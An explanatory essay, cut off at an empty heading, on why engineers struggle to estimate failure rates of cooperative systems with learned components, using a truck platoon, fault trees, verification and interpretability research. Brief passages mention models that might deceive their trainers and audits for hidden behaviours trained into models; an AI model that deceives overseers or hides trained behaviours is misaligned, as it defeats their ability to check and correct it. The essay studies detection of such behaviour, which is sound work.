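# Why the behaviour and failure risk of learning-enabled cooperative systems are hard to predict

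## Cooperative systems, learned components and the idea of risk

A cooperative system is a group of separately built or operated units that coordinate to do a task by exchanging messages or watching one another. Examples include truck platoons, drone teams, warehouse robots that share an aisle and groups of software agents. Many such units now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Before a cooperative system goes into service, its makers and regulators usually want to know how often it will fail and how much damage a failure will do. Some safety engineers doubt that anyone can answer these questions well for systems with learned components.

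Engineers who work on cooperating machines often use a narrower definition. In *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication*, Pop, Scholle and colleagues describe a European research project on systems with wireless links, several stakeholders, a changing membership and an unpredictable environment. They also assume that no single party is responsible for the whole system. A truck manufacturer can tell its brake supplier how reliable the brakes must be, but nobody has that authority over a line of trucks from rival firms, which are reluctant to show each other their designs.

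### A platoon of five trucks

Suppose five trucks from five makers drive in a line on a motorway, close enough to save fuel. A person drives the lead truck and the other four follow automatically. Each truck has a forward camera and a learned component that turns the picture into a label such as "speed limit 80" or "stationary vehicle ahead". Each also broadcasts its speed, braking and latest label by radio.

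Now snow half covers an 80 sign. The component in the third truck misreads it as a 30, and the truck brakes. What happens next depends on the gap, the load and the road surface. It also depends on whether the fourth truck's software, which another firm wrote, brakes in response to the radio message or waits for input from its own camera.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon of this general kind. Its sign reader is a neural network that sorts images into 43 classes of German traffic sign, and the network's output sets the speed limit used in the vehicles' safety checks. The paper calls the network's mistakes "reasoning failures" because they can occur even when the camera and computer are working perfectly.

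The sign reader gets its behaviour from training. People first label a large collection of images. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, millions or billions in big vision systems. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the labelled images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. Engineers then run the finished network on labelled images that they kept out of training. The test error rate is the share of these images that the network gets wrong.

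The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about new ones. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that fail in practice. A conventional part comes with a written functional specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, according to the report. No document defines what a 30 sign looks like in pixels, so engineers have little to check the component against except more examples.

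### How engineers estimate risk

Risk combines the probability of an adverse event, one that causes harm or serious loss, with its consequences. It can come mainly from severity, as with a rare reactor meltdown, or from frequency, as with moderate car crashes. Engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. That level is a social question and varies with the setting. An air force, for example, may accept a risk in an aircraft that an airline would not.

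The traditional estimate starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and look for the causes of each. For the platoon, the list would include "a truck fails to brake when the one ahead brakes hard" and "a truck brakes hard for no reason". Engineers then estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable.

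Fault trees are one way of getting the likelihood. The harmful event stands at the top, and below it are the smaller events that would produce it, joined by "and" and "or". Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, gives a simple tree in an introduction to IEC 61508, a widely accepted general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. Adapted to automatic emergency braking in the platoon, it amounts to a short sum:

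collision rate = h × (p + q) + c × u

Here h is the hourly rate of emergencies, p is the probability that the braking function fails to operate, and q is the probability that it operates but does not prevent the collision. The second term covers braking that should not have happened, which occurs c times per hour and leads to a collision with probability u.

Some invented figures illustrate the sum. Suppose an emergency arises once in 10,000 hours, p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that false braking occurs once in 10 million hours and causes a collision one time in ten. The collision rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in eight million hours. Perfect hardware would reduce p to zero but lower the collision rate by only a twelfth. Most of the risk comes from q, the probability that the function does not do its job even though everything switched on. Fowler makes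 the related criticism that safety practice in some areas of transport has concentrated on the reliability of safety functions and paid too little attention to how much risk they remove when they work.

Engineers have data for p. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Concepts and Requirements*, describe how manufacturers build reliability databases from reported failures, warranty claims and returned products from installations around the world. A common type of brake valve may have years of such records. q includes the chance that a newly trained camera component will miss a stationary vehicle in low sun, and no comparable data exist for that.

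The targets come from standards such as IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted rates for dangerous failures. The last column of the table below converts the hourly rates into years, using Lundteigen and Rausand's rounding of a year to 10,000 hours.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand | One failure in roughly |
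|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

Traffic lights at a junction might need level 1, and electronic flight controls level 4. Rigorous safety engineering has a good record in aviation. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

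### Random and systematic failures

The failure databases work because parts wear out in a statistically regular way. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, defines a random failure as one that nobody can predict with certainty, although its rate may be predictable. One valve may fail tomorrow or in twenty years, but among ten thousand valves, the number that fail each year will be fairly steady.

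A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, software or data, and it recurs whenever its trigger recurs. If one maker's trucks all carry the same sign reader, they can all misread the same half-covered sign. The rate of systematic failures is the rate at which their triggers turn up in use. To calculate it, an engineer has to know what the triggers are and how common they are on the road.

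IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures differently from software and other systematic faults. Lundteigen and Rausand apply the target rates in the table to random hardware failures. For systematic faults, engineers choose from checklists of techniques such as formal specification, modular design, restricted programming languages and several kinds of testing. They aim to make the contribution of these faults negligible, but do not calculate it.

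Even before AI, engineers mostly did without a numerical estimate of failure risk for ordinary software. They relied on a disciplined process and a written specification, and accepted compliance as grounds for confidence. Learned components undermine this approach. According to the National Academies committee, the established techniques against systematic failures in software are not generally compatible with components that are not driven by a specification.

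The National Academies summary puts the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, at 97.0 per cent at the end of 2024, and compares it with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The gap is real, but the comparison is loose because ImageNet accuracy counts mistakes per image, while the safety standard counts dangerous failures per hour or per demand. A camera component that labels ten images a second with a 3 per cent error rate would mislabel about 1,080 of 36,000 images an hour. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the next frame would correct the label or a radar would contradict it. To estimate the rate of dangerous failures, engineers would need to know how the errors cluster and which ones matter, and the benchmark score does not include that information.

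### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world. Nobody can predict which face of a fair die will come up, even knowing that each has a probability of one in six. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are also uncertain, and observing more rolls reduces that uncertainty.

The platoon's engineers face mostly aleatory uncertainty about whether there will be fog on the motorway next Tuesday. Their uncertainty about how often the camera component misreads signs in fog is epistemic, at least until somebody collects enough foggy images. The National Academies committee describes a practical way to check whether more data will help, which is to plot accuracy against the amount of training data and see if the curve is still rising. Other errors come from sensor noise, mistaken labels or things no camera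 can see, such as a vehicle around a corner. Better sensors or more careful labelling can remove some of these errors, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the equipment.

Risk assessment handles aleatory uncertainty well because a failure rate summarises it. Assessment becomes difficult when the rate itself might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Johnson's claim and the argument behind it

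In *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, presented to a symposium of safety engineers in York, Johnson (2018) says that when an autonomous system relies on AI, engineers have trouble reasoning about how likely accidents are and how serious they would be. Chris Johnson, then a computing professor at Glasgow, explains in the abstract that control applications must "use previous training sets to guide their response to novel situations". He notes that likelihood and consequence have guided the allocation of limited safety resources for more than forty years. He does not call such reasoning impossible, and his stated aim is to keep the foundations of risk assessment. The abstract does not mention cooperation between systems.

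In a coursework brief for students, *Techniques for Supporting the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Johnson (2016) asks how a regulator could be sure that any changes in software's behaviour as it learns will not endanger safety. In a second brief, *Identifying the Major Safety Concerns from Machine Learning*, Johnson (2018) asks how anyone can know that training sets will suffice for less constrained real environments, and offers high marks for credible numerical estimates of probability and consequence, especially validated ones.

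Others have since raised similar concerns. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, link AI and open environments to uncertainty in the safety assurance of automated driving. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report from a workshop of specialists that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, say that machine learning inevitably has rare "long-tail faults" that make it unfit for safety-critical tasks, so they pair it with verifiable safety monitors. These informed opinions show that the concern has lasted, but they do not establish that the estimate cannot be made.

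For cooperative systems, the argument needs more steps than Johnson's sentence contains. The version below is a reconstruction and should not be read as Johnson's own:

1. Neither the internals of a learned component nor its specification reveals its failure rate.
2. The training and test data do not represent the situations to come.
3. The system changes after engineers have tested it.
4. Nobody can enumerate the interactions between units, and the units' failures are not independent.
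5. Direct testing is too short to reveal rare failures.

Conclusion: engineers cannot estimate the probability of failure well enough before deployment.

In the platoon, premise 1 means that an engineer who inspects the sign reader finds a mass of numbers but no rule about snow. Premise 2 concerns the half-covered sign that was in nobody's image collection. Premise 3 applies when one of the five makers updates its software in March, after the platoon passed its tests in January. Premise 4 covers the fourth truck's response to the third truck's mistake. Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, trace the problem to the lack of an overall authority, unavoidably incomplete models and increased uncertainty. Premise 5 applies because a target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours is far beyond what five trucks on a test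 track can show.

An engineer might derive the failure probability from the design, infer it from test scores, combine separate figures for the five trucks, or run the whole platoon and count failures. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 each rule out one of these methods, and all four must hold, because one working method would be enough to predict the risk. Premise 3 affects every method, because any estimate can go out of date when the system changes. It might be almost enough by itself to support the conclusion for a platoon with weekly updates, but it adds no support if the software is frozen.

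The conclusion also depends heavily on what "well enough" and "before deployment" mean. A slow warehouse robot behind a fence may need only a moderately low failure rate, which testers could plausibly confirm, while a platoon at motorway speed needs a far lower one. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the integrity level that engineers claim before installation, based on design and tests, from the level that operating experience later shows the system achieved. The conclusion concerns only the claim made before installation.

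Johnson's sentence covers the consequences of failure as well as its probability, but none of the five premises is directly about consequences. Including them requires a separate claim that engineers also cannot estimate well enough, before deployment, how bad a failure will be. An engineer might know exactly how often the third truck brakes for no reason and still not know whether the usual result is a jolt for the driver behind or a five-truck pile-up.

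## What "unpredictable" means, and what opacity does and does not prevent

Premise 1 is that neither the internals of a learned component nor its specification reveals its failure rate. People often express this more loosely by calling such components unpredictable. That word has at least five meanings, and only some of them imply that a failure rate is hard to estimate.

- Random output: the same input can produce different outputs. Software agents built on language models often choose their words partly by chance, so one request can lead to different actions on different days. The platoon's sign reader normally gives the same label to the same picture.
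- Opacity: nobody can work out what the component will do by inspecting its internals.
- Sensitivity: a tiny change in the input can change the output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes neural networks as black boxes in which small changes can have significant effects.
- Unknown response to novel situations: nobody knows what the component will do with an input unlike anything in its training data.
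- Behaviour that appears only in interaction: each truck brakes sensibly on its own, but five of them in a line brake harder and harder towards the back.

### A die and two sealed boxes

Each throw of a fair die is unpredictable, but in 6,000 throws there will be about 1,000 sixes, and the count will almost always fall between 910 and 1,090. A slightly different flick of the wrist changes the result of a throw, but this sensitivity helps to spread the results evenly over the six faces, so the estimate still holds.

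For example, an engineer might test a sealed steel box with a button, a green lamp and a red lamp. Each press lights one lamp, and red counts as a failure. The engineer presses the button 10,000 times and sees red 20 times. If the mechanism never changes and one press does not affect the next, the failure probability is very likely between 0.12 and 0.31 per cent. The engineer can use this estimate without knowing what is inside the box.

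A second box looks the same but contains a hidden thermostat. Below 25 degrees it shows red once in 1,000 presses, and above 25 degrees once in ten. The engineer tests it in a laboratory at 20 degrees, sees about ten reds in 10,000 presses and reports a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The customer's room is warmer than 25 degrees for 5 per cent of the presses. The rate there is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595

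or about 0.6 per cent, six times the reported figure. Another million presses in the laboratory would only make the wrong number more precise. The same sum works for any number of conditions: multiply the failure rate in each condition by the share of use that takes place in it, and add up the results.

A probability can be estimated even when the single case is unpredictable. The die's output is random but its rate is known, and the first box is opaque but its rate can be measured. The engineer cannot estimate the thermostat box's failure rate because it depends on a condition that nobody thought to vary.

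Opacity contributes to that mistake. If the box had been open, the engineer would have seen the thermostat and run half the test at 30 degrees. An opaque component can still be measured, but engineers can't inspect it to find out which conditions to test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance, and the thermostat box is a simple case where that would be true.

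Sensitivity to small changes in input matters in a narrower way. If the sign reader labels one picture correctly, that is weak evidence that it will label a nearly identical picture correctly. But sensitivity does not bias an average over a large random sample of the pictures that the trucks will meet. Such a sample is hard to get because the trucks will meet novel situations, whose conditions were missing from the tests. Interaction makes the failure rate of the whole platoon hard to predict for a similar reason, since tests of one truck at a time do not vary what the other trucks are doing.

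### What designers intend and what they can specify

Inspecting the code of a conventional program helps partly because engineers can compare it with the program's requirements. Suppose the truck must never exceed the posted speed limit. Engineers might derive a requirement that the sign reader report each limit correctly at least 50 metres before the sign. In conventional software, they would keep breaking this requirement down until each piece corresponded to particular lines of code. A reviewer could then find out which lines fulfilled a given requirement and what any given line was for.

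With a neural network, this process stops at the sentence about 50 metres, because none of the adjustable numbers has its own requirement. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a system for specifying and verifying machine learning, says functional specifications are often impractical, if not impossible, to write. This is to be expected, because designers would have little reason to use a learned component if they could write the rules themselves.

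Some of what the designers intend is lost before training starts. They want the truck to obey only the signs that apply to it, which excludes a sign for the exit lane and the round "80" sticker on the back of a coach. The instruction "recognise speed-limit signs" doesn't cover either case, and a list of exceptions would never be complete. The labelled pictures settle a few of these cases, depending on what the photographers came across and what the labellers decided. The loss function then adds another distortion. A standard loss for classifying images treats all wrong labels alike, so it penalises reading an 80 as a 30 no more than reading it as a 70, although sudden braking to 30 on a motorway is much more dangerous.

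Engineers can count failures without a full specification of correct behaviour. They only need to recognise a failure when they see one, and people can usually agree, for example, that a picture shows an 80. The missing specification mainly rules out methods that compare a design with its requirements.

Opacity does affect the count of failures when people disagree about what a failure is. Suppose a truck brakes for a large piece of cardboard. One reviewer calls this a false alarm and another calls it sensible caution. If reviewers disagree like this about one braking event in 1,000, a claimed false-braking rate of one in 100,000 has no clear meaning, however many events the engineers record.

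### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training data also leave open much of what a network learns. A training procedure is underspecified when many different models would satisfy it equally well. The procedure returns one of them, and engineers cannot tell from the test score which kind they have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently under stress tests.

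An invented case shows how this could happen in the platoon. A manufacturer trains the sign reader five times on the same pictures, changing only the network's random starting values. All five versions label 99 per cent of the ordinary test pictures correctly. On snow-covered signs, two versions still label 90 per cent correctly, but the other three drop to 60 per cent. Perhaps the better two mostly use the shape of the digits, while the others use the outline of the whole sign. Both approaches work on clean signs, so the ordinary test does not reveal the difference.

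Reliability databases for ordinary parts assume that parts of the same type behave alike. Records from old brake valves help predict how new ones will perform because the manufacturer tries to make the same valve each time, and inspectors can measure whether it has succeeded. The assumption is weaker for trained networks, because two networks with the same training data, code and test score may still differ in ways that matter for safety.

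The models used in the 2020 experiments are now outdated, but the logic of the experiments applies to any finite test set, though the size of the effect could well be different in current models. The stress tests did expose the differences between versions, which suggests a partial remedy. A manufacturer who thinks of snow can test all five versions in snow and keep the best one, but underspecification can still cause failures in conditions that nobody thought to test.

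### What verification can prove

Neural networks may not remain opaque. Some researchers are trying to prove statements about them mathematically. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form of such a statement: for every input that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q.

The most common version is local robustness. An engineer takes one picture of an 80 sign and lets every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, up to a fixed amount. The verifier tries to prove that the label remains "80" for every picture in that range. Such a proof directly addresses sensitivity, and it covers the whole range, which testing could not do because there are far too many pictures to check one by one.

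*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) explains a basic method for proving that a network's outputs are safe. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values each later step can produce. If the final range is entirely safe, the proof is complete. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again.

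A verifier can prove a toy network safe for every input without running it on any of them. For example, a network might have a single input x between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds them and subtracts 0.5. A negative result would be unsafe. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the verifier first calculates a crude range of −0.5 to 1.5 for the result, which includes unsafe values. It then splits the input range at 0.5. In the lower half, the two neurons output 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The upper half gives the same range, so the result is never negative.

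The difficulty is scale. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting the range of each value in two would produce 2^3072 cases, a number with 925 digits. Modern verifiers calculate much tighter ranges and choose their splits more cleverly, but they still run out of time on hard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which each problem consists of a property, a network and a time limit. A tool scores ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

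They also describe a smaller problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds them, so results very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can change with the software and hardware.

The condition P imposes a more serious limit. A robustness proof for a picture of a clean sign covers slightly lighter or darker versions of that picture, so it does not apply to a picture of a sign half covered in snow. Ten thousand such proofs would cover ten thousand small neighbourhoods of pictures, and the snowy sign might lie outside all of them. Researchers can also prove more useful properties. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out specifications that require a driving controller never to issue an unsafe command within a defined region of inputs, though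 somebody still has to define the region so that it contains what the vehicle will meet.

A change in the contest's specification language may be important for cooperative systems. The older version could not express properties of several networks at once. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version can, so an engineer could in principle write a statement about how the third truck's sign reader and the fourth truck's braking network behave together, although proving it would be much harder than writing it.

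These proofs do not give a failure rate, because each one covers all inputs in a region regardless of how often they occur. Probabilistic verification can put bounds on the failure rate. The user provides a probability distribution for the inputs and a definition of unsafe output, and the algorithm divides the inputs into regions that it classifies as safe, unsafe or undecided. If the unsafe regions have a total probability of 1 per cent and the undecided regions 2 per cent, the probability of unsafe output lies between 1 and 3 per cent. Further splitting narrows this range.

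Boetius and colleagues tested their version on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It solved the problems in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Its bounds are guaranteed, unlike a statistical confidence interval. The general problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They point out that this leaves open which practical cases a computer can solve.

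Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that a learned component's failure probability can never be calculated from its internals, because it can be for a small network with a known distribution of inputs. The premise still looks right for the platoon's camera network, which is much larger and whose inputs from the road have no known probability distribution.

### What the neurons reveal

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The natural part to start with is the neuron, a small unit that combines several numbers into one. For years, many researchers thought neurons were a poor choice because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, known as superposition, was that networks use the same neurons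 for unrelated concepts when there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata retrained the image network with an improved architecture and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggested that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these shares depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

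Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as it does artificial features, which researchers extract with a second trained model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

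*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict when the neurons fire. AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

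Reactions to Cammarata's post were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes Chris Potts of Stanford as calling it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as understanding, since someone could know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to say what they will do together.

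An engineer who wanted to explain one output would also have many neuron descriptions to combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons.

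A perfect description of every neuron in the sign reader would not give the platoon's engineers a failure rate. They would have something like the labels in a fault tree without the "and" and "or" gates that join them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) argues that checking one neuron at a time would fail for models that might deceive their trainers, because deception, like all cognition, lies in how the components interact. The engineers would also lack the probabilities, because a description such as "responds to the left edge of a 3" does not include how often snow will produce that edge on an 80 sign.

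The descriptions are also imperfect. A 95 per cent success rate against random text is impressive for a short summary, but dangerous failures may occur once in millions of hours and could easily fall in the part the summary leaves out. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of certain neuron activations raised the language model's average loss by only 2.9 per cent. This helps anyone who wants a simpler account of the model, but it is less reassuring for a safety engineer because a small change in the average could include a large change in a few rare cases.

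Interpretability could be more useful to the engineer who is trying to find the thermostat. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers have altered through further training. Similarly, engineers inspecting the sign reader might notice that a neuron for the digit 3 also responds to a ridge of snow. They would then know to photograph snowy signs, but would still have to measure how often the sign reader fails on such signs.

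### Calculating a failure rate from structure

ARC is trying to estimate a network's probability of failure directly from its internals. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is their product, 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

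The example depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The analysis would have to establish independence from the structure of the network and the inputs, rather than assume it because the conditions looked unrelated. But people would not have to understand the analysis. Neyman and colleagues expect the explanation of a network to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible, and they want an algorithm to turn it into an estimate, in which case opacity to people would no longer matter much.

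So far the method works on very simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports estimates, calculated from the networks' internal numbers without running them, of the average output of plain networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Some estimates matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. With about as much computation as N test runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent, a range in which random testing is essentially useless. But these networks' internal numbers were random, and the networks had not learned anything.

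Training makes the problem much harder. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 adjustable numbers. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 but did not fully understand it. For most of the larger networks, which have up to 1,408, they would regard a structure-based estimate that merely matched random testing as a major breakthrough.

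Methods based on structure cannot always beat random testing by the margin ARC had conjectured. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture holds in several cases, but that an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. ARC's weaker principle, that some such method can always do at least as well as random testing, remains a conjecture.

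Even if ARC succeeded completely, the platoon's engineers would still have to describe the inputs their system will meet. ARC's estimates require a description of the inputs as well as the network, so Winer lists a way of handling real-world inputs among the ingredients ARC still needs. For example, engineers cannot learn how often snow half covers an 80 sign on a particular motorway by analysing the sign reader, because that depends on the weather and the road.

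## How training data limit performance in novel situations

Premise 2 is that the training and test data do not represent the situations the trucks will meet. Engineers who cannot calculate the sign reader's failure rate from its internals can still run it on labelled pictures and count its mistakes. This gives a good estimate of the failure rate on the road only if the pictures show similar situations to those the trucks will meet there, in similar proportions.

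### What a test score supports

A model generalises if it performs well on data it has not seen. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) includes the condition that the new data must come from the same distribution as the data used to build the model. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. For the sign reader, it would include how often the trucks pass a clean 80 sign at noon and how often they pass a muddy 60 sign at dusk.

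When this condition holds, a formula called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a test can be:

P(|true error rate − test error rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases, which must be independent, and ε is the largest gap the engineers will accept between the two rates. The formula contains nothing about the network, so it works just as well for an opaque component.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers an aircraft braking system that uses a camera to find "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The system is allowed to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It takes twelve pictures on the approach to a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai calculates that the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of pictures and still meet this limit, and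 sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. To have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test score is wrong by more than 1.2 percentage points, the engineers need 26,393 independent pictures from a representative distribution.

That number is achievable, and a figure obtained this way could go into a fault tree beside the hardware failures, as Pai does. The platoon's sum is missing q, the probability that the braking function operates but does not prevent the collision, and this figure would supply part of it.

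The calculation also treats the twelve results for one sign as independent. Pai defends this assumption, but it greatly affects the result. If the network has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each picture, it will miss seven or more out of twelve for about one sign in 20,000. If instead one sign in ten is dirty, and the network misses every picture of a dirty sign and no others, it still misses 10 per cent of pictures but fails on one sign in ten, which is 2,000 times as often.

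### When the mix changes

Because the sign reader's mistakes are systematic failures, the only element of chance is which pictures it receives. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. So the same network can have different failure probabilities on two roads, just as the thermostat box did in the laboratory and in the customer's room.

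Suppose the sign reader errs on 0.1 per cent of familiar scenes and 20 per cent of novel ones. If 0.1 per cent of the scenes in use are novel, the overall error rate is

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0012

or about 0.12 per cent. The table gives the same sum for other mixes.

| Novel scenes, as a share of all scenes | Overall error rate | Errors that come from novel scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 17% |
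| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 98% |

The component is the same in every row. An engineer who tested it on the first mix would report 0.12 per cent, but that figure would be wrong by a factor of nine on a road with the third mix.

In practice, the engineer may not know the 20 per cent figure either. If 5 per cent of scenes are novel and nobody knows how the component handles them, it might get them all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything up to about 5.1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality does not help, because further tests on familiar scenes would hardly narrow that range.

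Fernández Llorca and colleagues say that learned systems often perform poorly when real-world data differ even slightly from the training data. They give the example of vision systems that fail to recognise objects in new lighting, from new viewpoints or against new backgrounds. They add that badly specified fixed rules can generalise poorly too.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Surprisingly, engineers can estimate the share of novel scenes from data that contain none. The method is due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War. Suppose a fleet has recorded a million scenes and sorted them into types, and 500 of the types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

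share of future scenes of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ scenes recorded

which gives 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.05 per cent.

If we take one scene out of the collection at random, its type will be missing from the remaining 999,999 only if it was one of the 500 scenes whose type appeared once. The chance of that is 500 in a million. The next scene on the road is in almost the same position as the one taken out, provided that it comes from the same distribution, so this is also roughly the chance that its type will be new.

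Engineers could also leave the 500 scenes out of training and use them to test how the component handles unseen types. If it got 100 of them wrong, its error rate on unseen types would be about 20 per cent, probably within four points either way. Unseen types would then produce errors in only 0.01 per cent of all scenes, a tenth as many as the familiar types produce at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Showing that some situations are missing from the data is therefore not enough to support premise 2, because the missing part may be small and engineers may be able to measure it.

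The same recordings can give different estimates, depending on how the engineers define a type. If they use forty broad types, such as "motorway, snow, daylight", each will have appeared many times and the estimated unseen share will be zero. If they also separate the scenes by traffic density, road surface, angle of the sun and condition of the sign, perhaps 60,000 types will occur once, and the estimate will be 6 per cent. If they count every distinct picture as a type, the estimate will be 100 per cent.

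The most useful definition of a scene type would group scenes that the component handles in the same way. An 80 speed-limit sign with snow on its left half and one with snow on its right half look like the same type of scene to a person, but the network may classify one correctly and the other as a 30. Engineers will struggle to sort scenes this way if the network is too opaque for them to tell what it responds to.

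The estimate is also reliable only if future conditions resemble those in the recordings. Recordings made between April and September can support an estimate for next summer, but they contain almost no information about January. They also exclude anything that does not exist yet, such as a new design of roadworks trailer. The scenes must also be separate encounters. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will record the same overturned lorry fifty times as the truck drives past it. If the engineers count pictures, they will count this single event as fifty examples of its type, and the estimated unseen share will be too low.

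### Coverage and combinations of conditions

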